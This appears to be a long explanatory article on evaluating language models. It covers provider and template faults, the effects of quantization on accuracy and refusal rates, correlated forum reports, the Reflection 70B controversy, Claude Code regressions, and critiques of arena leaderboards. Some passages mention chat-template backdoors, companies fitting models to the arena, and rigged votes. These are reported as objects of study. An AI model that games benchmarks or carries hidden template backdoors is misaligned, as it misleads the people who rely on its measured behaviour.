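OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls, according to *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), although users tend to blame quantization for bad endpoints. Oliva writes that the parser is usually at fault. OpenRouter earns money from these providers' services, so it has some interest in a harmless explanation, but the Kimi case is consistent with this one. Oliva also reports that sending requests to better-performing providers cut the rate of faulty tool calls for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 from about 8 percent to about 1 percent. OpenRouter checks whether a call has a valid format, names a tool that the user offered, and supplies the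 right kinds of arguments, so a pointless search would still pass.

A verdict on a hosted model should therefore name the provider and the date. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data on speed, price and compatibility from late 2025. At that time, 23 of the 29 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They did not compare the quality of the providers' answers.

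### What compression changes

A 4-bit file divides a model's parameters into small groups and rounds each parameter to one of its group's sixteen allowed values. If those values run from -0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Formats differ in group size, in how they choose the sixteen values, and in which parameters they keep at higher precision, so "the 4-bit version" can mean many different files. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 compressed files of one model, from seven uploaders.

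The number of bits is an unreliable guide to quality, at least below four. In *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, Migdał tested files of the same model on 120 competition mathematics problems. One 3-bit file solved 73.3 percent and another 54.2 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for the uncompressed model. All the files with four or more bits scored close to the uncompressed model.

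Compression, like a change to a prompt, can alter individual answers without changing the average score. In Saha, Dipta and colleagues' *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), 4-bit compression of models that answer questions about images barely affected accuracy but changed 265 of 9,000 answers, or 2.9 percent. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that compression does the most damage on questions where the original model was already unsure. Users whose favorite prompts are near the limit of a model's ability will probably notice more changes than the average suggests.

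*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more striking result. The older model Vicuna 7B and its 6-bit copy each scored 52 percent on a two-choice test, but they were both right on only 29.4 percent of the questions, so each must have been right on about 23 percent of the questions while the other was wrong. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.106).

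Compression probably did not cause this. In the same study, Llama 3.2 3B scored 74.1 percent on science questions uncompressed, 62.8 percent at 8 bits and 62.0 percent at 4 bits. If compression were responsible, the mildest step would have caused nearly all of the loss. More likely, the researchers accidentally tested the original models in a different setup from the compressed ones, and the drop reflects that difference. They also describe 31.8 percent of Mistral 7B's answers on another test as flipped, but that figure includes questions that both versions got wrong.

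A fair test of a compressed model has to allow for variation between runs of the original. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a compressed model as lossless in practice if its results stay within the range of the original's repeated runs. In Migdał's measurements, two draws from the uncompressed Qwen model at temperature 1 gave the same next token only 48.5 percent of the time. The compressed files matched the original about as often, until the rate dropped sharply at around 3 bits. A user who gets a different answer from a 4-bit copy might well have got a different one by asking the original again.

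### Blinded comparisons and forum complaints

Nobody seems to have published a test in which people compare compressed files of one model without knowing which is which. Migdał came closest, but used a language model as the judge. He first had each file draw one pelican riding a bicycle and compared the drawings himself, but decided that one drawing per file left too much to chance. In July 2026 he repeated the test with five drawings per file, and Gemini 3.6 Flash compared them in pairs without being told their source. It could not reliably distinguish the uncompressed model from files with four or more bits. The smallest 2-bit file lost about 19 of 20 comparisons with an average file.

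This is good evidence that 4-bit compression does little visible harm to that kind of drawing. But a model judge may miss things that matter to people, and five drawings per file are too few to detect small differences. Hobbyists could run a stronger test by having one person rename the files and others compare several answers from each.

In August 2026, Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* tested a common Reddit complaint that every compressed file, even at 8 bits, is worse than the original. The 8-bit and 4-bit files differed little from the original on science questions and on following instructions, and the 4-bit file also matched it on 89 programming tasks. The 2-bit file did somewhat worse on the science and programming tests. The 1-bit files did about as well as random guessing on the science questions, which fits well with another Reddit user's earlier complaint of "brain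 damage" in a 1-bit file.

The complaints about 8-bit files could still be right for other uses. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* measured how much compression shifted a different model's next-token probabilities. At 8 bits, the shift was nearly seven times as large on long documents as on science text, and about three times as large on non-Latin scripts. Shifted probabilities don't necessarily mean worse answers, but someone who works with long documents in Japanese may notice problems that English science questions wouldn't reveal.

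### Effects on measured safety

A wrong template can distort a measured refusal rate without changing the model. Suppose a tester counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". If the assistant marker is missing and the model continues the user's question instead of answering it, the output contains none of those phrases. The tester will count it as compliance, although the model has neither refused nor helped.

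Templates can also change behavior directly. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a template and a standing instruction, both safety-oriented, increased refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5 percent, and the models still answered every prompt in a harmless test set. That figure combines the effects of the template and the instruction. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) instead varied the template during training and tested every model with its standard one. Their safety results therefore don't show what happens when a user picks the wrong template, but their design is worth copying because a constant test format can't cause differences between models.

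The best evidence on compression and refusals comes from Kaya's tests of three small chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 adversarially worded requests when uncompressed and 34.8 percent in a 4-bit format. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it was not simply better at recognizing harm. The other two models showed no significant change on the 400 requests, but on a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B complied 6.2 percentage points more often than the original.

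These results do not show that 4-bit files generally refuse more or less often. When Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size, the average change was close to zero, so the direction of the change depends on the exact errors in a particular file. Another popular 4-bit format did not significantly change the behavior of either Llama or Qwen2.5.

Kaya's results for single answers show that testing refusals with a few prompts can mislead. In the second test, switching from the parent model to its 8-bit copy changed the judge model's label for 3 to 10 percent of the requests, depending on the model, but the overall rates did not change significantly. So if a parent model answers one prompt and its 8-bit copy refuses it, that is no evidence that compression made the model stricter. The labels were also uncertain. A judge model supplied most of them, and it agreed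 with Kaya's own labels on 78 to 90 percent of the answers checked, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60.

### Checking whether two people used the same system

When two users disagree about a model they run themselves, they can start by having their software print the token numbers it sends to the model for the same short conversation, then comparing the two lists. In the household cleaners example, a missing assistant marker would leave one user with 11 numbers instead of 14. A different standing instruction or date would also show up. vLLM's engineer recommends this check for the most subtle faults. The check covers only what goes into the model, so it would not have revealed Kimi's parser problem.

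The users should also compare file hashes, because a file can change while its name stays the same. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file almost always produces a different code. The uploader Unsloth replaced many of the Qwen3.8 files on August 19, 2026, soon after Migdał had tested them, so someone who downloads a file today may get a different version from the one he tested. For Kimi K2, the hashes of the parameter files would have matched before and after the fix, because the template code was in other files. The users would have had to compare those files as well, or the repository's revision number, which identifies a saved state of the whole folder.

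People who use an endpoint usually can't see the files or the tokens, so they need a reference deployment to compare it with. Artificial Analysis publishes the serving software version, numerical precision and main settings of its own reference deployments so that others can reproduce them. It also dates every result, because a provider can change an endpoint at any time.

Moonshot offers its own set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, because it says users otherwise can't tell a weakness of the model from a mistake in running it. The verifier first confirms that a provider enforces the correct sampling settings, then runs tests for particular faults. For example, a five-minute test detects broken image handling, and long mathematics problems expose errors that don't show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is practical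 for a provider but not for most forum users.

Another approach compares individual tokens instead of test scores. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much their outputs differed from a reference. The amount varied substantially between providers. A difference from the reference is evidence that an endpoint runs a different setup, but not that its answers are worse.

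Modified models rarely have an official service or a published reference, but a user can often make a basic reference by running the uploader's uncompressed files in current software with the recommended template. If a suspect copy or endpoint does clearly worse than this reference on the same few dozen prompts, over several runs at the same settings, the compression or serving software is probably at fault. If both do equally badly, the modification itself is a more likely cause, and testing the parent model the same way can help confirm it.

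## Why many forum reports may amount to few independent ones

Counting opinions is easier than running checks like these. If 100 forum users say that a merge beats its parent, it seems unlikely that all of them used a faulty template or had a lucky draw.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical basis for this reasoning in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters decide independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if each user independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two models, the majority of 25 users will pick it 85 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 users will pick it 98 percent of the time.

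On a forum, the argument holds only if the reports are independent and the people who post are typical of everyone who tried the model. They must also judge the answers without being influenced by the model's name, and they must all be using the same system.

### Effective sample size

Reports that agree because the model really is good are no problem. The problem is errors that agree. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one report, and r the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The average of n reports then has an error variance of

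$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Independent reports would have an error variance of σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent reports that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

| Number of reports | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

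If the errors in forum reports have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, 100 reports carry as much information as about 9 independent ones, and another 900 reports add less than one more. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 10. A correlation this small arises if a single shared cause, such as a faulty template that everyone copied, accounts for a tenth of the variance in the errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived upper bounds of this kind and called them "remarkably low".

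Nobody seems to have measured r for forum reports on language models. The closest figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families decided how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

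People did only somewhat better. Across three sets of texts, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate is rough, because Kohli drew labels at random from each text's totals instead of following individual people. It therefore excludes influence between people, and the correlation comes entirely from texts that mislead many readers at once. Forum users who all paste in the same well-known riddle can be misled together in the same way.

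Treating dependent judgments as independent can change a conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) that were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons from one category of questions. They found a significant difference in 79 percent of the samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52 percent when they counted each comparison once. On mathematics questions, the two methods almost never disagreed.

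More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, although three different companies made them. It would be a stretch to apply that number to people, but experienced hobbyists who learned from the same guides could plausibly overlook the same problems too.

### Influence from earlier ratings

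Forum users usually see what others have written before they post. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how seeing earlier ratings affected later ones on a news site where readers voted on comments. According to MIT News, the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments at random over five months. Because they chose at random which comments got an early boost, any later difference in ratings could not be due to quality.

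A fake positive vote on a comment made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote for it and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. Fake negative votes attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out. According to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), the fake votes drew more people into voting but did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least some of the effect was a change of opinion.

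The result may not fully apply to technical forums, because comments on IT did not show the positive herding seen in comments on politics, culture and business.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, where many hobbyists discuss models. One random up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average but had no such effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent, so Reddit's users did not correct unfair negative votes as the news site's readers had. The exact percentages are uncertain because a few very popular posts dominate the averages. Reddit also shows high-scoring posts to more people, so an early vote can raise the final score without changing anyone's opinion.

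A thread about a modified model probably works much the same way. If the first two replies are enthusiastic, the thread rises, and the people who then try the model have already read the praise. *When Sheep Shop* (2018), which found herding on two beer-rating sites, suggests hiding all ratings until a product has about ten. The first ten raters then can't influence one another, and later raters at least see an average that doesn't depend on one or two early opinions. A forum could hide first impressions of a new model in the same way.

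### Who posts, and about which models

Suppose 1,000 people try a model and half of them like it. If 10 percent of those who like it write a post, but only 2 percent of the others do, the forum will have 50 positive reports and 10 negative ones. A reader will see 83 percent approval instead of 50 percent. With 10,000 users, the forum would have ten times as many reports but still show 83 percent approval. The formula for effective sample size does not capture this error, because the error shifts the average instead of making it less precise.

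Readers also tend to hear about the models that did well in early trials. 10a Labs counted roughly 338 new safety-modified models a month. If five people compared each one with its parent, and every model was exactly as good as its parent, about 11 a month would still win all five comparisons by chance. Those 11 would look better than their parents, and the rest would get little attention.

### Names and expectations

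A user who downloads a model has usually read its name and description first. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the study, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer, and invent funny phrases for sets of letters. Beforehand, each person read a page that described the model accurately, or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same company.

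Before using the model, people who thought it was stronger than it really was gave its intelligence an average rating of 5.46 out of 7, while those who thought it was weaker than it really was gave 4.79. After the tasks the gap narrowed but remained, even though the first group was using weaker models on average. The model's description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the real model. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their ratings changed, but the quality of the work did not.

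The evidence that the gap remains after use is weaker than the evidence that it existed before. The paper describes statistical tests of the ratings before use and the changes afterwards, but not of the remaining gap. A GPT-5 judge scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.3, although the human raters agreed with one another no better.

Expectations do not always affect later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who were led to believe that AI was supporting their input device expected to perform better, but they neither performed better nor rated the device higher afterwards. However, their task was pointing at a target, which gives immediate feedback that a short story or a piece of advice doesn't. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the descriptions likewise affected people's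 behavior most in the most open-ended task, although that task always came last.

Judge models can be sensitive to names too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false labels shifted their preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. The label "Claude" raised scores regardless of which model wrote the text, and "Gemini" lowered them. A hobbyist who uses a judge model to rank merges should remove the models' names first.

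None of these experiments used modified open-weight models. An obscure merge's name may mean little to most people, but a label such as "uncensored" describes what users are supposed to notice, and the model card often adds claims about quality. Everyone who reads the same card starts with the same expectation, so this bias also makes their reports dependent on one another. Hiding model names removes the bias, as long as users can't recognize a model from its style.

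### Reflection 70B

The remaining premise, that everyone is using the same system, fails when faults like those in Kimi K2's tool calls affect only some users. With Reflection 70B, people disagreed about which model they had tested.

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small startup HyperWrite, announced this modified version of Llama 3.1 70B as the world's top open-source model. He said that a method called reflection tuning had taught it to notice and correct its own mistakes. Its reported scores included 99.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Air Street Press, an investor's publication, thousands of people shared the news, AI influencers wrote glowing reviews, and within a day the model was the top trending one on Hugging Face. Staff at Hyperbolic, which hosted the model, praised it publicly. Some researchers doubted the scores from the start.

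The launch also gave people a test that favored the model. In one of the launch examples, the model was asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and it first answered two and then corrected itself. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer had used examples like this in training. Users who repeated the question would therefore have learned little about other tasks. Self-correction can also look impressive on questions that an ordinary model would have answered correctly the first time. When the blogger Iaso asked a compressed copy to add 2 and 2, it answered 3, said this was wrong, and then answered 4.

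On September 7, Artificial Analysis reported that the published model scored the same on MMLU as the older Llama 3 70B, and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposedly built on. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when the files were uploaded. Artificial Analysis then tested a private version over the internet and found it impressive but not as good as claimed (VentureBeat, 2024). Artificial Analysis could not verify which model it was testing. Some users kept posting that the model worked very well for them. Others noticed signs that the private version was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude, and one publicly accused Shumer of fraud. He apologized on September 10, saying he had gotten ahead of himself.

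About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem with the model files, training data and test code. He attributed some of the high scores to a bug in the test code. VentureBeat (2024) later listed the corrected results. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7 to 70.8 percent and the GSM8K score from 99.2 to 95.2, while the MMLU score rose from 89.9 to 90.9. These figures still come from the model's makers, and the MMLU score is hard to reconcile with Artificial Analysis's first test unless the files or the scoring differed.

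Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of the strange behavior but denied that the private version had used Claude. Not everyone believed him, and one Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way. The post-mortem did not settle that dispute, but Shumer acknowledged that the model had not achieved the scores he first reported.

None of the premises of the argument from numbers held here. People knew the model's name and the claims about it, read one another's praise, and used at least two different versions. One benchmark run by an outside company was better evidence about the published files than thousands of shares, because its errors depended little on enthusiasm for the model.

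### Correct complaints about Claude Code

Informal reports can also be right when formal tests find nothing. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic investigated and traced the complaints to three changes, which it describes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

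- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

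The company writes that at first it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and could not reproduce the problems through staff use or in tests. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the idle-session bug from its staff. Users found it because, between them, they worked under far more conditions than the tests covered.

Effective sample size matters less for finding faults, because one report that others can reproduce is enough to show that a fault exists, while showing that a model is good on average takes many independent reports. If a bug appears under conditions that 1 percent of users meet, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 users with unrelated habits will encounter it, and a 95 percent chance with 300 users. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

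This case is well known because the complaints were right, so it doesn't show that complaints usually are. Users' standards rise over time, so people will also complain about models that haven't changed. Suppose a real fault occurs in one month out of ten. If users complain loudly in 90 percent of the months with a fault and 20 percent of the months without one, only a third of the waves of complaints will coincide with a real fault. A wave of complaints is therefore enough reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model has a fault.

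Software updates, replaced files and endpoint changes can affect modified models, and their makers rarely have a team of testers, so users' complaints may be the only warning anyone gets. Unlike with a hosted product such as Claude Code, though, a company can't silently change a model file that someone has already downloaded.

### Detecting faults and explaining them

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse, but they had much more trouble telling why. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. From outside, three separate faults looked like one general decline. According to Willison (2026), the models themselves were not to blame. That claim rests on Anthropic's own account, though the company had little reason to invent three mistakes.

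The faults in hosted open-weight models followed a similar pattern. Users blamed quantization for problems that OpenRouter usually traced to the parser. Finding the cause of a bad answer is harder than noticing one, because it requires changing one part of the system at a time. But a few well-documented cases aren't enough to show that communities generally detect faults better than they explain them, and many people noticed no problem in the first days of Reflection 70B.

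Communities can explain more about a model when they have its files. A comparison posted on GitHub suggested that Reflection 70B was based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1 as announced, which would also explain why its MMLU score matched Llama 3's. Claude Code's users had no access to the files of the models behind the tool.

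## Pairwise voting arenas and their critics

Arenas avoid several of the problems that misled people about Reflection 70B. The largest arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. By November 22, 2026, its text chat ranking was based on 9,241,799 votes across 428 models, according to Arena (2026).

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into one Bradley–Terry score per model. If models i and j have scores s_i and s_j, the predicted chance that i beats j is

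$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j)/400}}$$

The odds that one model beats another depend only on the gap between their scores, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If model A beats B two times out of three (odds of 2 to 1) and B beats C equally often, A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. The site needs to infer results this way because 428 models form 91,378 pairs.

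A tie counts as half a win for each model, which pulls their scores together. If one model wins 55 percent of the decisive votes against another but 44 percent of all votes are ties, its overall share is 52.8 percent, and a rating gap of 35 points shrinks to just under 20. Ties don't always mean that two models are equally good. Tang (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were 37 percent more common on very easy questions and 35 percent more common on highly objective ones. Two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie on that question, even if one is much better at other tasks.

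Small gaps take many votes to confirm. A gap of 35 points corresponds to a win rate of 55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of telling that apart from 50 percent, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of decisive votes between the two models must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The 1.96 sets how far from 50 percent a result must be to count as significant, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent chance of getting one. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

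| Score gap | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 200 | 76% | 27 |

If 35 percent of votes are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 1,200 votes. A forum thread with 30 side-by-side reports could detect a 200-point gap but has little chance of detecting a 35-point one.

Most gaps near the top of the ranking are smaller still. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by 7 points, so it was expected to win 51 percent of votes between them. Ranks can make such differences look larger than they are. In Arena's table of February 26, 2026, the models ranked 36th to 60th were within 18 points of one another. The site now also shows a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank each model could hold within the margins of error.

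### What blind voting fixes

The site reveals a model's name only after the vote, so the name can't sway visitors. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the reveal don't count. Some visitors ask a model its name, so the site also discards those conversations, which account for less than 4 percent of votes.

Voters don't see how others voted on the same answers, so early praise can't spread among them. The site also counts everyone who votes, while a forum reflects only the views of people who write posts. As in any side-by-side trial, the effects of hard questions and harsh raters largely cancel out, which is why voters' rising standards hardly changed their choices between two models.

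Voters bring their own prompts, so no single person's favorites decide the result. Popular riddles could still have too much influence, so the site limits how many votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this removes about 10 percent of all votes.

An arena serves each model to every visitor through a single endpoint chosen by the site, so a fault there affects all of that model's votes. A high score means only that voters preferred the model's answers. They may not have checked the facts, and preferences can differ between groups of voters, as the age differences in HUMAINE showed.

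### Private testing and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), the best-known critique of the site, examined 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, as in Messing's simulation of selective reporting. Arena gives a model with about 3,500 votes a margin of error of roughly 10 points, or a standard error of 5. The highest score among 50 identical models will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points.

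LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also puts the inflation at 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and adds that it fades as new votes come in. It rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which private testing added more than 100 points, on the grounds that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. That objection seems right about gains from luck, since an 11-point lead raises a model's expected win rate from 50 to 51.6 percent. If the versions really differ, choosing among them can add much more, but the chosen version is then really better at winning votes. It may not be better at anything else, and Singh and colleagues suspect that companies are fitting their models to the arena.

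Llama 4 also showed a simpler problem, which matters more to people who download models. The high-scoring version was one Meta had customized to appeal to human voters, not the one on Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and announced that they would test the downloadable version and change their rules.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google had a sampling rate of up to 34 percent, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A model that appears less often gets a less precise score, though not a biased one, and its maker gets less data to learn from. When Singh and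 colleagues trained a model with a large share of arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change.

LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues put open models at only 8.8 percent of the data, and said the true share was 40.9 percent. The disagreement was mostly about definitions. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the parameters. Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7 percent, so their total of 38.5 percent is close to LMArena's figure.

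"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 205 models that had silently disappeared from voting, although the official list had 47. Of the 205, 64 percent were open-weight or open-source. Removals can also distort scores, because the chain of comparisons treats a win in 2023 as equal to a win in 2025, even if visitors now ask different questions.

Both sides have commercial interests. Several critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

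The site has since adopted some of the critics' five recommendations. It publishes a list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to pairs that appear often. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. But Arena's policy, published on April 30, 2026, still lets companies test several versions in private, with no fixed limit on the number, and does not require them to publish the results. It also doesn't require open and proprietary models to be retired at equal rates. Once the site starts testing a public model, however, the company can't stop the test or withhold the score.

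### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting as few as two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003 percent, could change the top-ranked model. First place went from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another.

In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have unusual influence because the fitting method moves a score in proportion to how surprising each vote is. A model with a predicted 95 percent chance of winning loses almost twice as much from a defeat as one with an even chance.

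Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging deletion of votes, whereas a margin of error describes the variation expected from chance. Removing a small, carefully chosen share of the votes can reverse a ranking that chance is unlikely to change. If a million votes between two models split 502,000 to 498,000, the lead is four times the typical chance variation, so a new sample of voters would almost certainly favor the same model. Deleting 4,001 votes at random would leave the lead almost unchanged, but deleting 4,001 of the leader's wins, or 0.4 percent of all votes, would reverse it.

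Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the leaderboard's overall order. Moving one model past another by more than their margins of error took, on average, 13 times as many targeted vote changes as moving it just ahead.

Rankings from MT-Bench were much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74 percent, to replace GPT-4 with Claude v1 at the top. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions explain the difference. Those may have helped, but MT-Bench also compared only six models of very different quality, and a wide lead takes more deletions to overturn. Careless voting can't explain why removing just 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader in a ranking of basketball teams. Users have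 good reason to treat the top few models as tied unless their margins of error are clearly separate.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Votes from people who barely read the answers move win rates toward 50 percent. If a tenth of the votes are random, a model that should win 60 percent of the time will win 59 percent. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. That may be a small change in score, since two dozen models can rank within 18 points of each other.

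Dishonest votes are worse because they can all favor the same model. According to research that Huang and colleagues summarize, a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking, and hiding the models' names gives limited protection because a determined voter can often recognize a model from its answers. Proposed defenses include logins, limits on how often someone can vote, and automatic detection of suspicious patterns. Arena has filtered out voters with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025, but it doesn't report how many rigged votes get through. An arena run by hobbyists would be easier to influence, since a few of an uploader's friends could supply a noticeable share of its votes.

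*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, gives an idea of how many votes are poor. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same Nvidia open-weight base model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the results blind. The researchers discarded 394 of the 1,685 votes as noisy, including those from people who had not had time to read both answers. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. This shows that most people could spot a bad answer, but it is weaker evidence that they compared two good ones carefully.

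### Length and formatting

The longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes in the first round of *RSI Arena*. The longer answers may have been more complete, or they may only have looked more impressive, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that founded Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in response length and in the number of headings, bold passages and list items. It estimates how much each of these helps a model win, then removes those effects from the model's score. In the 2024 estimates, a length difference of one standard deviation was worth about 43 points, while the other three features were worth 3 to 5 points each. On hard prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.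 Style control has been the site's default view since May 2025.

Style control can decide a comparison between two modified models. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, Nvidia's own assistant led the best agent-trained assistant by 1,182 points to 1,161. With style control, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

It's unclear whether style control corrects enough. For a second round, the agents received the votes on their models and three more days of training. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model gained 172 points relative to Nvidia's assistant even with style control. Its first answers may have been too short to be useful, in which case the gain was deserved. But across all ten models, changes in human ratings had no clear link to changes in benchmark scores. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write longer answers could likewise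 win votes without making it more capable.

### When two models are near-copies

A finetune or merge usually resembles its parent much more than it resembles other models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether the Bradley–Terry formula still works for such pairs. They labeled pairs in the public vote log for April 2023 to August 2024 as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from the same company, or unrelated. Then they added a multiplier k to the formula, written here with scores in units of natural log-odds:

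$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k\,(s_i - s_j)$$

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. If the scores of two versions imply a 55 percent win rate for the better one, it should win 57 percent of decisive votes, and if they imply 70 percent, it should win 76 percent. In one case, the scores of two versions of the Chinese model Yi-Large implied a 55 percent win rate for the better one, but it won 65 percent of their 229 decisive votes.

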